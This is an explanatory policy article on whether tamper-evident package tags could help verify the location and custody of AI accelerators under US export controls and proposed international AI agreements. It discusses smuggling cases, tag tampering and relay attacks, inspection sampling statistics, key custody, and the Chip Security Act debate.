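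NVIDIA already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that uses signal delay and server data to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would make the tool mandatory for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses its records in audits. NVIDIA also checks customers' sites after shipment.

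Pings work only when a chip has power and a network connection. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, or it may be a spare in storage. Someone then has to check in person, and a tag could help them confirm which chip they have found.

### How the smuggling cases worked

Four US criminal cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026 involve about $974 million in restricted chips and servers (Faisal, 2026, *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*). At the $30,000 per accelerator assumed earlier, that would be about 32,000 accelerators, or fewer if the total includes the rest of each server. In each case, prosecutors say that a front company bought the hardware legally, the paperwork named a customer who never received it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent it on to China.

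Every chip on this route is genuine, so a dielet would pass its check in Florida, Southeast Asia and China. The dielet would expose the scheme only if someone checked the chip where it was not supposed to be, or went to the named customer and asked to see the chip.

The main thing a tag would add to an audit is a secret key sealed in the chip's package, which is much harder to move or copy than a label. Chips and servers already carry serial numbers, so an auditor could ask to see a particular chip even if it had no tag. But anyone who can move a label can make one server look like another, and the court records in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describe relabeled goods, as well as an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

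Package tags would not stop some leaks. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the sale of 130 servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips, and called a senior NVIDIA manager the "central figure" (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)). An insider with access to the registry could give a diverted chip a clean record. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, cites an investigation into how chips made by TSMC ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. If those dies left TSMC unpackaged, a tag inserted during packaging would have come too late.

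### Which tasks suit a tag?

| Task | What a package tag could show | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an export at customs | Whether the chip is the one on the license | Access to the package |
| Checking a resale | Whether the maker enrolled the chip, and who last registered it | Owners who report sales |
| Inspecting a declared site | Whether a particular chip is there that day | An inspector on the spot |
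| Tracing a seized chip | Which buyer it was sold to | An intact tag |
| Following a chip between inspections | Nothing | Pings or cameras |
| Finding out what a chip computes | Nothing | Measurements on or around the chip |
| Finding out who uses it remotely | Nothing | The cloud company's customer records |

Customs officers could use package tags to check chips that have no power, but checking more than a small sample would hold up the port. Most accelerators cross borders inside finished modules or servers, where the cold plate blocks a reader from above, so an officer would have to open the equipment to read the tag.

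Tags would be easier to use at resale. A buyer of used accelerators usually has physical access to them at some point, and has a reason to check whether the previous owner reported them stolen or still has to account for them to the government. A registry that refused to record a transfer to an unlicensed buyer would also make the chip harder to resell legitimately, but would do little to stop a buyer who never meant to resell.

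The last row matters more as companies rent chips instead of buying them. A Chinese company can use accelerators in Malaysia over the internet without moving them. Even a perfect tag on every chip would not reveal this use, because the chips could all be where their licenses say they are. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills, addresses remote use, and NVIDIA says it is applying the Commerce Department's new remote access rules worldwide.

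Proposed international agreements on AI go further than US export law because they would also limit what countries do with chips they legally own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists chain-of-custody records for chips, inspections of chip factories, and audits of inventories. Tags could support all of these. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes continuous on-site checks of how declared sites use their chips, using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Tags could confirm that the monitored chips are the registered ones, but the other tools would have to show what those chips were doing.

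### When the owner has something to hide

SHIELD's user was a buyer who wanted accurate information about a part. The buyer had both the part and the device that read its tag, and lost money if the answer was wrong. In a dispute over smuggled chips, however, whoever controls the chip may want the check to fail or give a false answer.

A chip holder's simplest response to inspection is to refuse access, and tags can't help with that. Legal remedies include a seller cutting off a customer who turns inspectors away, or a treaty treating refusal as a violation. A holder can also keep chips at a secret site. Finding it takes informants, power bills or satellite images. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report export violations, passed the Senate in May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

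A holder can also destroy a tag. DARPA wanted dielets to break easily to protect buyers, who can reject a part that doesn't respond. An inspector can't reject a data center's accelerators, and they work just as well with broken tags, so a dishonest owner could break the tags and blame their fragility.

Moving a tag takes more work. The smuggler puts a genuine chip's tag on a dummy to satisfy the inspector, then sells the genuine chip, whereas a counterfeiter uses the tag to sell a fake. If the tamper sensors catch 90 percent of removals, the figure used earlier for the try-and-check attack, the smuggler has to remove about 100 tags to get ten that still pass. Ten accelerators then leave the country, and ten dummies take their places. The other 90 go back into their racks and keep earning money, although their tags are dead or report tampering. Each failed attempt therefore exposes the smuggler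 only to suspicion, while a counterfeiter would lose a donor chip.

The holder might not need to move the tag. In a relay attack, a device in the dummy picks up the reader's challenge and sends it over the internet to a second device held against the real tag. The second device then sends back the real tag's answer. Thieves have used relay attacks against contactless cards and car keys. SHIELD's cryptography doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because every message is genuine.

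Measuring the response time can limit the attack. A relay over 1,000 kilometers of fiber adds about 10 milliseconds to the round trip, while one encryption takes about 2 milliseconds even with a slow clock, so a reader could reject an answer relayed from another country. A relay from the building next door would be much harder to detect because it might add only microseconds. Inspectors could reduce that risk by putting the module, with no cables attached, in a metal box that blocks radio signals.

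### When does a dead tag count as evidence?

A dead tag is suspicious only if tags rarely fail on their own. Suppose someone has tampered with one tag in 1,000. If 5 percent of the rest have failed naturally, as in the earlier estimate of assembly losses, the chance that tampering killed a dead tag is only about 2 percent. If one in 1,000 has failed naturally, the chance is 50 percent, and if one in 10,000 has, it is 91 percent. SHIELD's published results give no failure rate for dielets in packages.

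Makers have already sold millions of accelerators without tags, so the owner of an untagged one can say that it predates tagging. This excuse doesn't work for a model whose maker tagged every unit from the start. Tagging only new models suits AI chips better than the obsolete parts SHIELD was meant for, since new AI chips come out every year or two and the old ones gradually lose their value. But every maker whose chips matter would have to take part. Otherwise a country could build a data center with untagged chips from a supplier outside the system.

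Tracking chips by their package tags would also require packaging plants to report their failure rates honestly. A plant that assembles a million accelerators a year might report that 3 percent failed its tests when only 2 percent did. It could then sell 10,000 working accelerators without tags or registry entries, and an inspector who checked every registered chip would not detect them.

To catch this, inspectors would have to compare the number of dies entering the plant with the finished packages and scrap leaving it, and examine the scrap themselves. The factory inspections and inventory audits in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would do this. Tags make the count of finished packages harder to falsify, but the count of scrap still depends on inspectors, cameras and records.

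### Inspecting 100,000 chips

An inspector doesn't have to check every chip. If a share p of a large stock has missing or false tags, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 percent and each check is reliable, a 95 percent chance of success requires n = 299 checks. This number hardly depends on the size of the stock, so 299 checks would be enough for 100,000 chips or for a million. The table applies the formula to a stock of 100,000 and assumes, as before, that opening a server tray takes five minutes.

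| Chips with missing or false tags | Share of the stock | Random checks for a 95% chance | Time for one worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 72 (one rack) | 0.072% | 4,160 | 347 hours |

A B300 server normally holds eight accelerators, so the 130 servers in the Taiwanese case would contain 1,040. If all of those accelerators had come from one stock of 100,000, a team of four could probably have discovered the loss in a day. Discovering that a single rack was missing would take the same team more than two weeks of eight-hour days.

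The inspector has to draw the sample from the registry and ask to see those particular chips. A sample drawn from the racks can't include chips that have left the building, so it could reveal their removal only if the holder had replaced them with dummies.

The checks also have to be spread across many racks, because a smuggler will probably take whole racks. Checking four whole racks of 72 chips would save time and cover 288 chips, almost the full sample, but if 1 percent of the racks are bad, it would have only about a 4 percent chance of finding one. The inspector therefore has to open nearly 300 trays across the site, and opening each one takes four accelerators out of service for a few minutes.

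Surprise is just as important, because a holder given a week's notice could borrow chips from another site or bring some back. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes the sound objection that the proposed Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. The holder should learn which chips the inspector wants only after the inspector arrives, and should have minutes to produce them. Tags would help when a company has several sites, because it could not present the same chip under two different labels on the same day.

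If a check misses half of the false tags, the inspector needs 598 checks instead of 299. False alarms are harder to deal with. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, checking 100,000 honest chips would produce about 100 false alarms. Even with a sample of 299, an inspector who treated any failure as a violation would wrongly accuse about 26 percent of honest companies.

A dishonest owner can hide smuggling among these failures. In the example above, the smuggler left 90 accelerators with damaged tags in the racks. A full check would find about 190 failures where the inspector expected 100, far too many to be chance. A sample of 299 would contain, on average, fewer than one failure with or without those 90.

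The inspector therefore needs a second test for any chip that fails. Powering up the chip and checking the key on its own die would clear most genuine chips. If this test also wrongly failed one genuine chip in 1,000, and for unrelated reasons, a full check of 100,000 chips would usually produce no false accusations. The inspector could not run the second test on an accelerator that no longer works, and might have to send it back to its maker.

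Money limits how often officials could check chips. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the agency that polices chip exports operates on a fraction of the sums involved in the smuggling cases. At five minutes each, one worker would need about 176 hours to open all 2,107 servers in the inspection that EconoTimes mentions. A tag that staff could read without opening the server would save far more time than one with a faster circuit.

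### Who would insert the tags?

Few companies can package advanced accelerators. NVIDIA depends on TSMC's CoWoS, a process for joining processors and memory on an interposer. In *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges*, Hart (2026) calls CoWoS the sharpest supply bottleneck in AI hardware. Tagging would be practical because tags added at a handful of plants could cover most of the world's leading chips. Inspectors could also stay at those plants permanently, which would be impossible to do at every data center.

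The same concentration gives a few companies, and the governments that regulate them, control of the whole system. A plant that enrolls the tags could leave some out, enroll one twice or keep copies of the keys. China would have little reason to trust tags inserted in Taiwan under US rules, and the United States would be just as wary of tags that a Chinese plant inserted in Huawei's processors. An agreement between them would probably require each side to let the other watch the tags being inserted.

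Each side could also check a random sample of blank tags for an altered design using the TRUST program's methods, but this would not reveal whether somebody had copied the keys.

### Who would hold the keys?

SHIELD's shared keys work badly between rivals, because whoever runs the server can forge any tag. If the United States ran it, China would have to trust an American server for evidence that a Chinese company had hidden its chips. If both countries had the keys, either could make false tags and blame the other. An international agency could hold the keys instead, but it would be an obvious target for both countries' spies.

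With public-key signatures, each tag would generate its own private key and never release it. Both countries would keep the full list of public keys, so an inspector from either could check a tag without relying on the other's server. The tag would probably need to be larger than a dielet, but an accelerator package has room for a larger tag.

The two sides would also have to agree on how to choose the challenge, the number the tag must sign. A holder who knew it beforehand could have the real tag sign it, send the chip away and replay the answer later. If one side picked the number alone, the other might suspect it of leaking the number to a friendly holder. Instead, each side could choose a random number, exchange sealed commitments so that neither could change its choice, and then combine the two numbers.

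Since nobody can update a tag once it is inside a package, its signature method also has to stay secure for as long as the tag is in use. A large quantum computer could break the compact public-key methods in common use, but would not pose the same threat to AES with a 256-bit key. ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, has signatures of at least 2,420 bytes. At the 6,250 bits per second of Northrop Grumman's link, sending one would take about three seconds, compared with less than a tenth of a second for a common 64-byte signature. That is short compared with the five minutes it takes to open a tray, so the main drawback would be the larger circuit and the power it needs.

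Public keys solve the problem of who can check a tag, but they don't prove that the tag was ever in the right package. Inspectors from both countries could sign each enrollment record at the plant, so that neither country could later deny it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that shared export controls would be hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement. A tag registry would have the same weakness, because a country that left could keep its chips, and its rivals would have only a list of what it owned when it stopped allowing inspections.

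### The dispute over hardware mandates

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that the present system relies too much on buyers telling the truth. FDD Action cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, NVIDIA's most advanced at the time, that smugglers had brought into China. In the four cases Faisal describes, the first sale looked legal, so better checks on the first buyer might not have been enough. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials have also found gaps in NVIDIA's own checks.

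The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that NVIDIA's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not comment on Foster's account. The association's claim is hard to defend for location software, because NVIDIA itself decided to require Fleet Intelligence.

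The association's objection is stronger for package tags. Nobody has published a test of a dielet in an accelerator, or of any package tag against an owner determined to cheat. A mandate would also make every buyer pay for tagging, including any accelerators ruined in the process, although most buyers are honest. China objects to the bills on other grounds, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

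Tags would avoid a common fear about tracking hardware, that the seller could use it to spy on a customer or shut down its chips. A SHIELD-style dielet has no wires to its host chip and no network connection, so it can't read the host's data or turn the host off. A foreign buyer could take a few apart to confirm this. Adding wires so that staff could check the tag over the network would bring the fear back.

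The Chip Security Act's wording makes an early tag mandate unlikely. The March text limits the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, and no company sells a tag for accelerators. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to study other methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Until a manufacturer tests a tag in a real accelerator package, auditors will have to rely on printed serial numbers and the cryptographic keys in chips they can power on.
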